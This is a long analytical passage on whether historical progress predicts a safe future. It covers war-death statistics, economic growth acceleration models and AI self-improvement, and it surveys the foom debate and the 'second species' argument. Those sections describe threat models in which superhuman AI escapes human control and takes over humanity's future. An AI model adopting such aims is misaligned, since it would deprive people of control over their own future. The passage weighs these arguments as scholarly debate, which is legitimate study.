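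Statisticians who doubt that this is a trend point out that the sizes of wars are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the total. The two world wars account for most of the soldiers killed in wars between states over the last two centuries, whereas no single adult is tall enough to change the average height of a crowd by much. The average of a heavy-tailed quantity can look reassuring until another extreme case raises it.

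In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb studied more than 500 conflicts from the past 2,000 years. They adjusted death tolls for the growth of world population and applied extreme value theory, which engineers also use to plan for floods, adapting it because a war can't kill more people than exist. They estimated that the true average death toll is considerably higher than the recorded average, because the worst possible wars are so rare that the record probably doesn't include them. They also found no trend in the time between the largest wars. Wars that killed more than ten million people came more than a century apart on average, so seventy years without one is not unusual.

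In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began about every two years. Among the larger wars, one ten times as deadly was only about three and a half times as rare. Clauset then simulated many histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and found that periods as calm as the one after 1945 were common. He estimated that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

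Pinker answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism in a 2012 essay, *Fooled by Belligerence*. He wrote that his book describes a decline that has already happened, and that he never promised it would continue or claimed that a huge war was impossible. He added that the book discusses heavy tails at length and that much of its evidence concerns murder, torture and other violence outside war. This is a fair reply, but in making it Pinker gives up any claim that the decline makes the future safe, which the argument from past progress would need.

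Large wars are so rare that a test like Clauset's could easily miss a real improvement. In 2020, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård analysed 95 wars of all sizes from the same database, instead of focusing mainly on the largest. They found signs of a change for the better, most likely around 1950. Typical wars between states may well have become less deadly, but the data are too sparse to show whether the worst possible war has become less likely.

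### If progress brings the end closer

Even if technology has made life steadily better and safer so far, it could still be leading to disaster. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked on the natural extinction bound, makes this argument in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He starts with a graph of quality of life over time, which generally rises. If all progress, moral and political as well as technical, suddenly jumped a year ahead, the whole curve would move one year to the left. Because the curve generally rises, people at almost any date would be better off than they would otherwise have been. This is the usual case for speeding up progress.

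The usual case for speeding up progress leaves out the fact that humanity will end some day. Ord first considers an end on a fixed date, such as the day an asteroid hits. Advancing progress by a year would then make humanity skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final quality, which could be much higher. He also considers an end that progress brings closer, perhaps because some future invention kills everyone soon after its discovery. In that case, advancing progress by a year makes the end come a year sooner. People reach the better years earlier, but they get no extra ones and lose the year they skipped. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better.

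Ord gives the same argument in symbols in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Let *v*₀ be the value of a year now, *v*ₑ the value of a year at the end, and *d* the number of years by which progress jumps ahead. If the date of the end is fixed, the gain is roughly (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d*. If the end also comes *d* years sooner, the loss is roughly *v*₀ × *d*. Suppose the last years are ten times as good as the present ones. A one-year jump then gains the value of nine present years in the first case and loses the value of one in the second, so speeding up is worth it on average if the chance of a fixed end is above 10 percent. Ord thinks this is a promising way to rescue the case for progress. The loss in the second case also becomes a gain if *v*₀ is negative, as it would be for someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in human lives.

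Ord objects that historians can document rising living standards in great detail without learning which of the last two graphs describes our situation, because the curve rises the same way in both until the end. He says he isn't arguing against progress or for stagnation.

One could reply that Ord gives the distant future too much weight. In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a forum thread, one participant notes that his argument seems to assume a zero discount rate, so that a good year counts equally whenever it comes. If we care less about later years, getting the benefits sooner has some value even when there are fewer of them. Ord answers that this defends progress only as a form of impatience that leaves the people alive at the end worse off, and few enthusiasts for progress would want to rely on that defence.

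*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* also defends speed, arguing that a civilisation that destroys itself was probably fragile, badly governed and short-lived, so most of the future's value lies in worlds where humanity lasts until some outside event ends it. Progress helps in those worlds, so we should favour it. The essay concedes that this reasoning fails if self-destruction is much more likely, for example if it is fifteen times as likely as an outside end but the worlds that avoid it are only ten times as valuable. But total value is the wrong quantity to weigh. On Ord's formulas, the choice depends on how good a world's last year would be compared with the present one, and on whether hurrying would make self-destruction more likely.

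The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give the most developed reply in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They assume the world is already dangerous, and in their basic model the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Suppose we have to pass through a stage where the risk is 1 percent a year before we reach a safe one. Our chance of surviving is 37 percent if this takes 100 years and 61 percent if it takes 50. If no safe stage exists, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed. Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because it leaves us in the dangerous stage for good. Even a return to the technology of 1924 would mostly mean living through the nuclear standoffs again. Ord similarly allows that a jump ahead might be good if it skipped the risk of the period in between.

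They are also optimistic because people should be willing to pay more for safety as they get richer, since extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Risk might then rise at first and fall later, as some kinds of pollution have done. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

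Readers of an early draft raised two objections in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The model implied that a thousand-year halt would keep the risk constant, but one reader doubted this because nobody would be inventing new dangers in that time. The other objection was that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals, and may keep doing so however rich they become. The history of the arms race fits this objection well, since the United States was the richest country in the world when it built its first hydrogen bomb.

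The later paper addresses the first objection by considering risks that come from developing a technology. If each invention carries a one-time risk of catastrophe, like a trigger pull in Russian roulette, then going faster brings the risks forward without changing the odds, and stopping avoids them. Advanced AI might be like this if the main danger lies in switching on the first superintelligent system. Delay would then be useful if researchers used the time to make that system safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety improves only with time, regardless of other technology, and fast enough growth reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. Their model therefore supports speed if safety work speeds up along with everything else, but can support caution otherwise.

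The remaining option is to advance safer kinds of technology first, which Ord calls differential progress. He notes the awkward implication that if speeding up all progress is bad but speeding up some parts is good, speeding up the rest must be even worse than the average. The economist Tyler Cowen was less troubled by such trade-offs in Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (2019). He argued that better institutions increase both growth and stability, so in most practical cases we can have more of both. He admitted that the two sometimes conflict and that he had no solution for those cases.

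### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote *Anthropic Shadow*, describes a world in which civilisation's survival depends on what it invents. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. We have never drawn one, but we cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

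His main example is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. In reality, a bomb takes uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, so only states have built one. Nobody knew this would be so until physicists did the work. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and a battery, some of the millions of people able to destroy a city would have wanted to, and cities might not have survived for long. On this view, we avoided that outcome largely because of a lucky fact about physics rather than good judgement.

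Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at stopping dangerous acts. The danger could come from single individuals, from a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or from millions of people each doing a little damage. The remedies he considers include much stronger global government and surveillance of everybody, and he acknowledges that these carry serious risks, including tyranny.

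Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The balls drawn so far are weak evidence about the rest. If we count a hundred major inventions without a black ball and apply Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one in the next hundred is about 50 percent. That figure depends on the rule's uniform prior, and an optimist could choose another one. Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that a black ball exists.

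A common criticism of the urn metaphor is that inventions change one another's effects. Vaccines make some diseases less dangerous, and better detectors make it harder to smuggle a bomb. A technology that would have destroyed the world of 1900 might be manageable in 2100 because of what was invented in between. This is a good reason to doubt that danger simply accumulates with each invention. But the argument applies only where the defence is developed in time, and after 80 years of trying, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear missile attack.

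## Whether economic growth has changed pace before

People need time to prepare defenses against a dangerous invention, and how much time they get depends partly on how fast the economy and its technology are growing. Growth of 3 or 4 percent a year is normal today but would have been very unusual for most of history. In a blog post, *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong to list how long each doubling of the world economy has taken since the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years and the second about 600. The next six took roughly 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the one after it took 20 years.

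On DeLong's figures, output rose about fivefold between 1700 and 1900. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated from the 600-year doubling would have expected it to rise by about a quarter. Researchers broadly agree that growth sped up greatly around the Industrial Revolution. They disagree about whether the growth rate rose in a few sudden steps or continuously, and whether it is likely to rise again.

### Hanson's growth modes

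The economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, argued for sudden steps. He used 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. For most of that time output is really an estimate of population, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. He then fitted a model in which the economy passes through "modes", each with its own constant growth rate:

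| Mode | Time to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would bring a similar speed-up, which gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. His estimates of when this might begin range from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120. In a December 2000 revision, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a mode within the next century, which seems right for a projection from three past speed-ups. One of the three isn't economic, because it compares the growth of early human populations with the growth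 of animal brains.

The world economy has never doubled as fast as the 6.3 years in the last row. Hanson attributes the difference to industry still mixing with the older economy. He combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*), where a large *a* means that the new mode replaces the old one abruptly and an *a* near zero means that they blend slowly. He estimates *a* at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and only 0.094 for industry.

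Hanson's formula implies that the economy should have doubled in about 13 years at the start of this century, but it took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson also tested the model himself by fitting it only to data from before 1900. A simpler version, which adds four modes together, predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The version in the table, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold.

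### Growth that speeds itself up

On the rival reading, growth accelerated continuously, and farming and industry were minor departures from a smooth trend. The economist Michael Kremer argued in a 1993 paper on population since one million BC that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Unlike most goods, ideas aren't used up when people use them. If a farmer invents a better plough, every other farmer can copy it, so each discovery is worth more in a larger economy.

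David Roodman developed this approach in a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, using world output since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out random shocks, his equation is

(1/*y*) × d*y*/d*t* = *s* × *y*ᴮ

where *y* is output, *s* is a constant and the left side is the growth rate. If *B* is 0, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *B* is above 0, a bigger economy grows faster.

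The simplest accelerating case is *B* = 1, which is roughly what Kremer found for population. The equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *s* × *y*², which means that 1/*y* falls at the constant rate *s*. Starting from output *y*₀, the solution is

*y* = *y*₀ / (1 − *s* × *y*₀ × *t*)

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero when *t* = 1/(*s* × *y*₀), and output is then infinite. Since *s* × *y*₀ is the initial growth rate, an economy that starts out growing 2 percent a year reaches infinite output in 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into those 50 years.

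Roodman estimates that *B* is about 0.55 for world output. In the forum discussion of a later critique, he pointed out that output eventually becomes infinite at any value above 0. At 0.55, the same economy would take 91 years to get there instead of 50. When he fitted his full model, with random shocks, to the historical data, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years.

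Nobody believes this will happen. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues applied similar mathematics to population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. The equation lets inventions spread instantly and doublings arrive faster than anyone could build a factory, and it includes no limits on land or energy. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy could use up, his simulated boom ended in a collapse.

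He takes the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable and that something has to change before the date arrives. Andrey Korotayev, who also studies these curves, thinks the change is more likely to be a slowdown, and interprets the date as the point after which progress becomes steadily slower. The equation can't show which of them is right, because it stops being useful at the point where they disagree.

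The curve also fits recent decades badly. An economy on a smooth path to infinity in 2047 would have been growing by more than 6 percent a year in 2019, but average growth since 2000 had been less than 4 percent. The nineteenth century fits poorly too. When Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700 and ran it forward many times, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. The next two data points, for 1870 and 1913, were also unusually high. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks more like a real break from the earlier trend than a random fluctuation around it.

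### How good are the ancient numbers?

Both readings depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reported that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also found that the best of the newer archaeological data fits continuous acceleration slightly worse than the alternatives. He concluded that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, so it could have been a single event.

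Christiano accepted much of this in a long reply. Growth seems to have been faster between the years 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, but he agreed that a 50 percent error in the population estimate for the year 1 could erase that difference. He still preferred continuous acceleration, for three reasons. Growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the period with the best data, and a model with three constant growth rates fits that period terribly. Such a model also has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. And people believe in distinct revolutions largely because of traditional accounts of history, which are no more reliable than the population figures.

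Garfinkel's criticism weakens the forecasts more than the claim that growth rates can change. One well-documented acceleration is enough to support that claim, but it doesn't show how often accelerations happen. If the Industrial Revolution is the only solid case, neither Hanson's two weeks nor Roodman's 2047 has much support. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that growth came in bursts and that all of them are over. He adds that believing in bursts doesn't rule out dramatic forecasts, as Hanson's projection shows.

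### Why acceleration stopped, and how AI could restart it

The strongest evidence against another acceleration is that income per person in the leading industrial countries has grown at a fairly steady rate for more than a century, a period with much better data. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time, and none produced a lasting acceleration. World output has also fallen well behind the old accelerating trend over the last half-century, according to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*.

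One explanation is that extra output stopped producing extra inventors at the same rate. Until about 1800, extra output mostly went to supporting a larger population, and some of the additional people had new ideas. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Ideas also became harder to find, and many industries now need more and more research to keep improving at the old pace.

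AI could restore the loop if it can do the work of people, including researchers. Companies could then spend their profits on computers that run more AI workers, whereas they can't use profits to increase the number of human adults. Roodman illustrates the effect with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many resources and each produces twice as much. With four times the output to invest, the economy next adds four units to each input instead of one, for a total of six. Output then rises ninefold, to 6 × 6 = 36, compared with fourfold in the first round.

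In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine whether automation could raise growth roughly tenfold in this way. They conclude that it is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be very confident of it. Their doubts include regulation and tasks that prove hard to automate.

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang raised the second of these doubts in a 2023 essay, *Why Transformative AI Is Really, Really Hard to Achieve*, arguing that the slowest-improving parts of the economy limit the growth of the whole. Suppose a project consists of ten equally long steps, one after another, and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. The project still takes a tenth of the old time, so people can finish at most ten times as many projects. This is a good argument against unlimited growth, but there could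 still be a very large burst. A tenfold increase over 20 years would be growth of about 12 percent a year. How long the burst lasts depends on whether AI eventually learns to do the tenth step.

### Is AI research already feeding itself?

AI research might speed up before the wider economy does, because better AI can help build better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether this effect is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. If a 10 percent gain in efficiency raises the amount of further improvement per year by more than 10 percent, progress accelerates by itself. If the increase is smaller than that, progress slows down unless companies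 keep adding people and chips.

The condition for acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
- The response of AI ability to more efficient algorithms is about 6.5. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
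- The response of research effort to AI ability is the number nobody knows. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to speed up the company's research by that much. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, below the required 15 percent.

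Different estimates could move this result in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent per point. But one of the studies they cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort has only tripled, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the figure to rise as models improve, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

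Such an acceleration could still end quickly. If two processes each use half the resources needed to train a model, and AI reduces one to nothing, efficiency only doubles. Better algorithms may also depend on ever more chips, and local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI might also become very good at improving AI while the rest of the economy changes slowly, because a computer can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a new way of running a hospital works takes much longer.

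### How often single technologies jump ahead

Economic growth averages over thousands of inventions, so it could stay smooth even if one technology jumped ahead. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a machine's output had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

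The group found ten events across 38 trends that clearly jumped more than a century ahead of the earlier trend. Twelve of the trends contained at least one such jump. Researchers had picked these trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so the share is probably lower for technologies in general. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but not so rare that forecasters can ignore them.

The clearest example of a sudden jump in technology is nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also describes a jump that came from steady progress. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they couldn't cross the Atlantic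 non-stop until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. AI could produce a similar surprise, since a system that can do nearly all of a job still needs a person's help, and a slightly better one may not.

Past measures of AI showed no such jump. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best chess program never leapt ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. Image recognition didn't make such a leap in 2012 either, when AlexNet famously demonstrated what neural networks could do. These are narrow tests from before the current generation of AI, so they provide little evidence about systems that can do research.

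Grace also found a smaller example of a curve that runs to infinity. The size of British warships had been accelerating along a trend that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Shortly before then, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years.

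### Faster growth and better lives

How far a technology jumps ahead of its trend is a poor guide to how much it matters, and doesn't show whether its effects are good. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size but made little difference to most people's lives. The cotton gin, which strengthened American slavery, was only 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend by AI Impacts' estimate.

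An economy can grow faster without making the average person better off. By Hanson's figures, farming sped up growth more than industry did, but the extra food mostly fed a larger population instead of improving the average life. Industry eventually made most people much richer because output grew faster than population. If AI starts another acceleration, the extra output could go into chips and power stations for more AI, and total output would then soar whether or not people got a share of it.

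## The claim that human intelligence has driven history so far

If machines produce an economic boom, whether people share in it will depend partly on who decides how to use the gains. Until now people have made all such decisions, because no other animal or machine could. Supporters of one version of the changed-conditions reply therefore argue that technology served people because human minds directed it, so the past is a poor guide to technology that human minds don't direct.

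### The argument step by step

1. Human minds invented every past technology, decided what to use it for, and fixed it when it did harm.
2. The native capacity of those minds barely changed. Two centuries of rapid progress cover about eight generations, too few for evolution to make people much cleverer.
3. If AI becomes better than people at nearly all mental work, it may become the main source of plans and inventions.
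4. The condition under which people made the record would then no longer hold.
5. So the record is weak evidence about what comes next.

The human ability to fix mistakes matters most to this claim. London's new sewers and John Snow's work on cholera are two examples. Leaded petrol took decades to deal with, but chemists worked out how it harmed people, and governments eventually banned it. The people who made these mistakes and the people who fixed them thought at about the same speed and could understand one another's work.

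Step 2 needs a small qualification. IQ scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, probably because of better schooling and nutrition. Writing and computers also let people solve problems that their ancestors couldn't. An optimist could say that AI is another such aid. The reply to this depends on step 3. A chemist with a faster computer still does the chemistry, but a chemist who can't tell whether a machine's proposal is any good is in a new position.

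Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that past technological progress is no guide to how advanced AI will turn out, not that it will turn out badly.

### Good's machine and Vinge's singularity

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave an early version of the argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

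Good (1965) wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that such a machine would be the last invention man need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Most of the later debate about AI risk concerns that proviso, but Good didn't dwell on it. He wrote that the survival of man depended on building the machine early, and he wrongly thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

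Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, put the argument in historical terms. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such simulations much faster still would take us as far from the human past as we are from the lower animals. He called this event the Singularity, a point where our old models of the world stop working. He argued that these machines would not remain our tools, since humans aren't the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

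Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, using one trend to predict the end of all the others. He wrote that if his prediction failed, hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and people would enjoy a golden age, but progress would end.

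If our models stop working at the Singularity, we can't justify confident forecasts of either disaster or abundance. Vinge was fairly consistent about this. He thought human extinction was possible, and he also imagined a universe full of benevolent gods.

### How should anyone forecast something new?

Hanson, the economist who described growth as a series of modes, argued about this with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in many blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. The two men disagreed about whether a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it went from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, which they called "foom". Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

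For comparison, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and demonstrated video conferencing and linked text in 1968. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone how computers could help people build better computers, but his team never became radically productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

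Yudkowsky thought this comparison was hopeless, and his reasons apply well beyond Engelbart. He divided forecasting problems into three kinds:

- Sometimes we understand every part, as with a moon rocket, and can calculate a result that nobody has ever seen.
- Sometimes the new case comes from the same barrel as many old ones, and we do best to ask how those turned out. *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, a later post by Yudkowsky, gives the example of Japanese students who expected to finish essays ten days early. They finished one day before the deadline, which is also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.
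- Sometimes the causes themselves have changed. Past cases are then a poor guide, and the best we can do is reason about the new causes and draw loose conclusions.

He put AI in the third group. His example was Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, and its pace depends partly on how fast they think. If minds a million times faster took over the work, each would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the old pace to continue. He thought we shouldn't extend a trend past a change in what produces it. This is the most general form of the changed-conditions reply, which applies the same reasoning to rising welfare.

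Hanson replied that every comparison ignores some details. A hammer resembles a wall mask if you are decorating a room, and a lightning rod if you are standing in a storm, so we have to ask which features matter for the purpose. Hanson preferred concepts that economists had tested for decades to ones Yudkowsky had worked out for himself. In an earlier exchange, when Yudkowsky claimed that no past situation was close enough to AI to be useful, Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, proposed using the class of cases in which somebody predicted an event supposedly unlike anything before it.

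Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". He could choose the origin of life as the comparison, Hanson could choose the invention of farming, and a sceptic could choose the prophecies in the Book of Daniel. Yudkowsky proposed looking at mechanisms instead. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates either by noting that it killed other people or by knowing what its poison does to nerves and muscles. Only the second method would work on a drink that nobody had tried.

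He seems right about the principle, but his method had little track record. He admitted he couldn't think of a historical case in which the two methods had conflicted. The atomic bomb may be one, since physicists who understood fission could see before 1945 that explosives were about to become much more powerful than the slow past trend suggested. But that is a single success picked in hindsight, and people who reason about causes also get them wrong. A commentator at Econlib (2013) gave the sceptics' view that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination.

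The method also supports less than Yudkowsky later claimed. By his own account, it can yield only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side. The prediction that progress should speed up arguably meets that standard, but predicting that the results will be terrible requires further premises about what the new minds would want.

Hanson's method doesn't support the argument from past progress either. He extrapolated from earlier growth modes to another enormous speed-up, though he gave a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series wouldn't continue roughly as before. So both men expected the familiar growth rate to be a bad guide in the long run, but they disagreed about the danger. In *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira (2024) put Hanson's probability of doom below 1 percent and his own at around 50 percent.

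### The second species

The worry about losing control does not depend on foom. *AGI safety from first principles* (Richard Ngo, 2020) restates the worry as the "second species argument". Its premises are that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that those AIs will act on their own in pursuit of large, long-term goals, and that these goals will by default conflict with what people want. The conclusion is that the AIs will gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

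The argument gets its appeal from a comparison with other animals. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who calls this comparison the gorilla problem. Gorillas and humans share ancestors who lived about ten million years ago, and gorillas now depend on human decisions. Russell attributes this to our intelligence. Joe Carlsmith (2024), a philosopher who takes AI risk seriously, likes the comparison but calls the argument "very far from airtight logic".

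Yudkowsky went much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, with consequences severe enough to threaten human survival. Ngo was more tentative. He wrote that reasonable people could doubt all four of his premises, but he thought the stakes justified serious work on them. Borrowing an illustration from Russell, he argued that if a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, we should prepare even if we doubted both the message and the aliens' hostility.

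### Was it intelligence or culture?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that individual brainpower doesn't explain human dominance. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Local Aboriginal people lived partly on a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills ate plenty of it but didn't know how to prepare it, and they grew weaker, probably because raw nardoo destroys vitamin B1. Both died. A third man, John King, survived because the local people took him in. The explorers weren't stupid, but they lacked knowledge that other people had built up over generations.

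Henrich also cites experiments that compared toddlers with adult chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well at problems involving space, quantities and simple tools, but the toddlers were far better at learning by watching someone else.

This creates a difficulty for the human-intelligence argument because, according to step 2, native intelligence barely changed. Human power grew enormously over the same period, so knowledge, trade and institutions, rather than differences in native intelligence, have to explain most of the growth. A list of objections compiled by AI Impacts applies this point to AI: if humans dominate other species because they communicate and store information, an AI that is cleverer than any individual would not necessarily dominate anyone.

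An AI doesn't have to start from nothing, because it learns from much of what people have written. Developers can also give what one copy learns to every other copy, whereas each human child has to learn to read from the beginning. *Limits to Learning* treats cultural evolution as a layer of learning on top of what each individual brain does, and AIs that share their discoveries could have such a layer too. Calculators have no such layer and can do only one kind of task.

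Henrich's view therefore counts against the idea that a single AI working in isolation could outwit the world, and it supports Hanson's point about Engelbart. It is much weaker evidence that people would stay in charge among millions of AIs that shared a culture of their own. AIs would still need people and experiments to learn what nobody has written down, such as how a particular factory really runs. That might slow the change by years, perhaps more.

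### Does self-improvement run out?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machines will race far ahead of people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions without enough support. One of his targets is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which treats the speed of improvement as effort divided by difficulty. Let *I* be an AI's ability and *R* the difficulty of improving it further. Once the AI does its own research, effort grows with ability, so

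d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I* / *R*

where *c* is a constant. What happens next depends on *R*:

| Difficulty of further improvement | Result |
|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to ability (*R* ∝ 1/*I*) | Ability reaches infinity on a finite date |
| Stays the same | Exponential growth |
| Rises in proportion to ability (*R* ∝ *I*) | The same gain every year |
| Rises faster than that | Smaller gains every year |

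Kremer's work on population suggested the equation in the first row. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis* explains that Bostrom supports it by claiming that ability had been doubling about every 18 months. If steady human effort achieved that, each further gain must have been getting easier. Thorstad objects that it was hardware that doubled, while ability rose much more slowly, so gains have been getting harder. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has added a roughly similar number of rating points.

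This is good evidence against assuming the first row, but it doesn't show which of the other rows is right, partly because intelligence has no natural unit. Chess programs, for example, gained rating points steadily as they went from losing to amateurs to beating every human alive. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI was not yet speeding up its own research enough to sustain acceleration, which fits Thorstad's doubts, although they expected the effect to grow.

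Most of the human-intelligence argument would also hold if AI research had diminishing returns. Step 3 requires AI to overtake people, and ordinary investment in chips and research could achieve that without an intelligence explosion. Slower progress would mainly help by giving people more time to notice mistakes while they could still understand them.

### Would AI's aims differ from ours?

If AI takes over most planning and invention, people will lose the leading role, but that is bad for them only if AI's aims differ from theirs or leave them out. A child with good parents does well without being in charge. The human-intelligence argument contains no premise about AI's aims, so it needs one to support the conclusion that AI will turn out badly.

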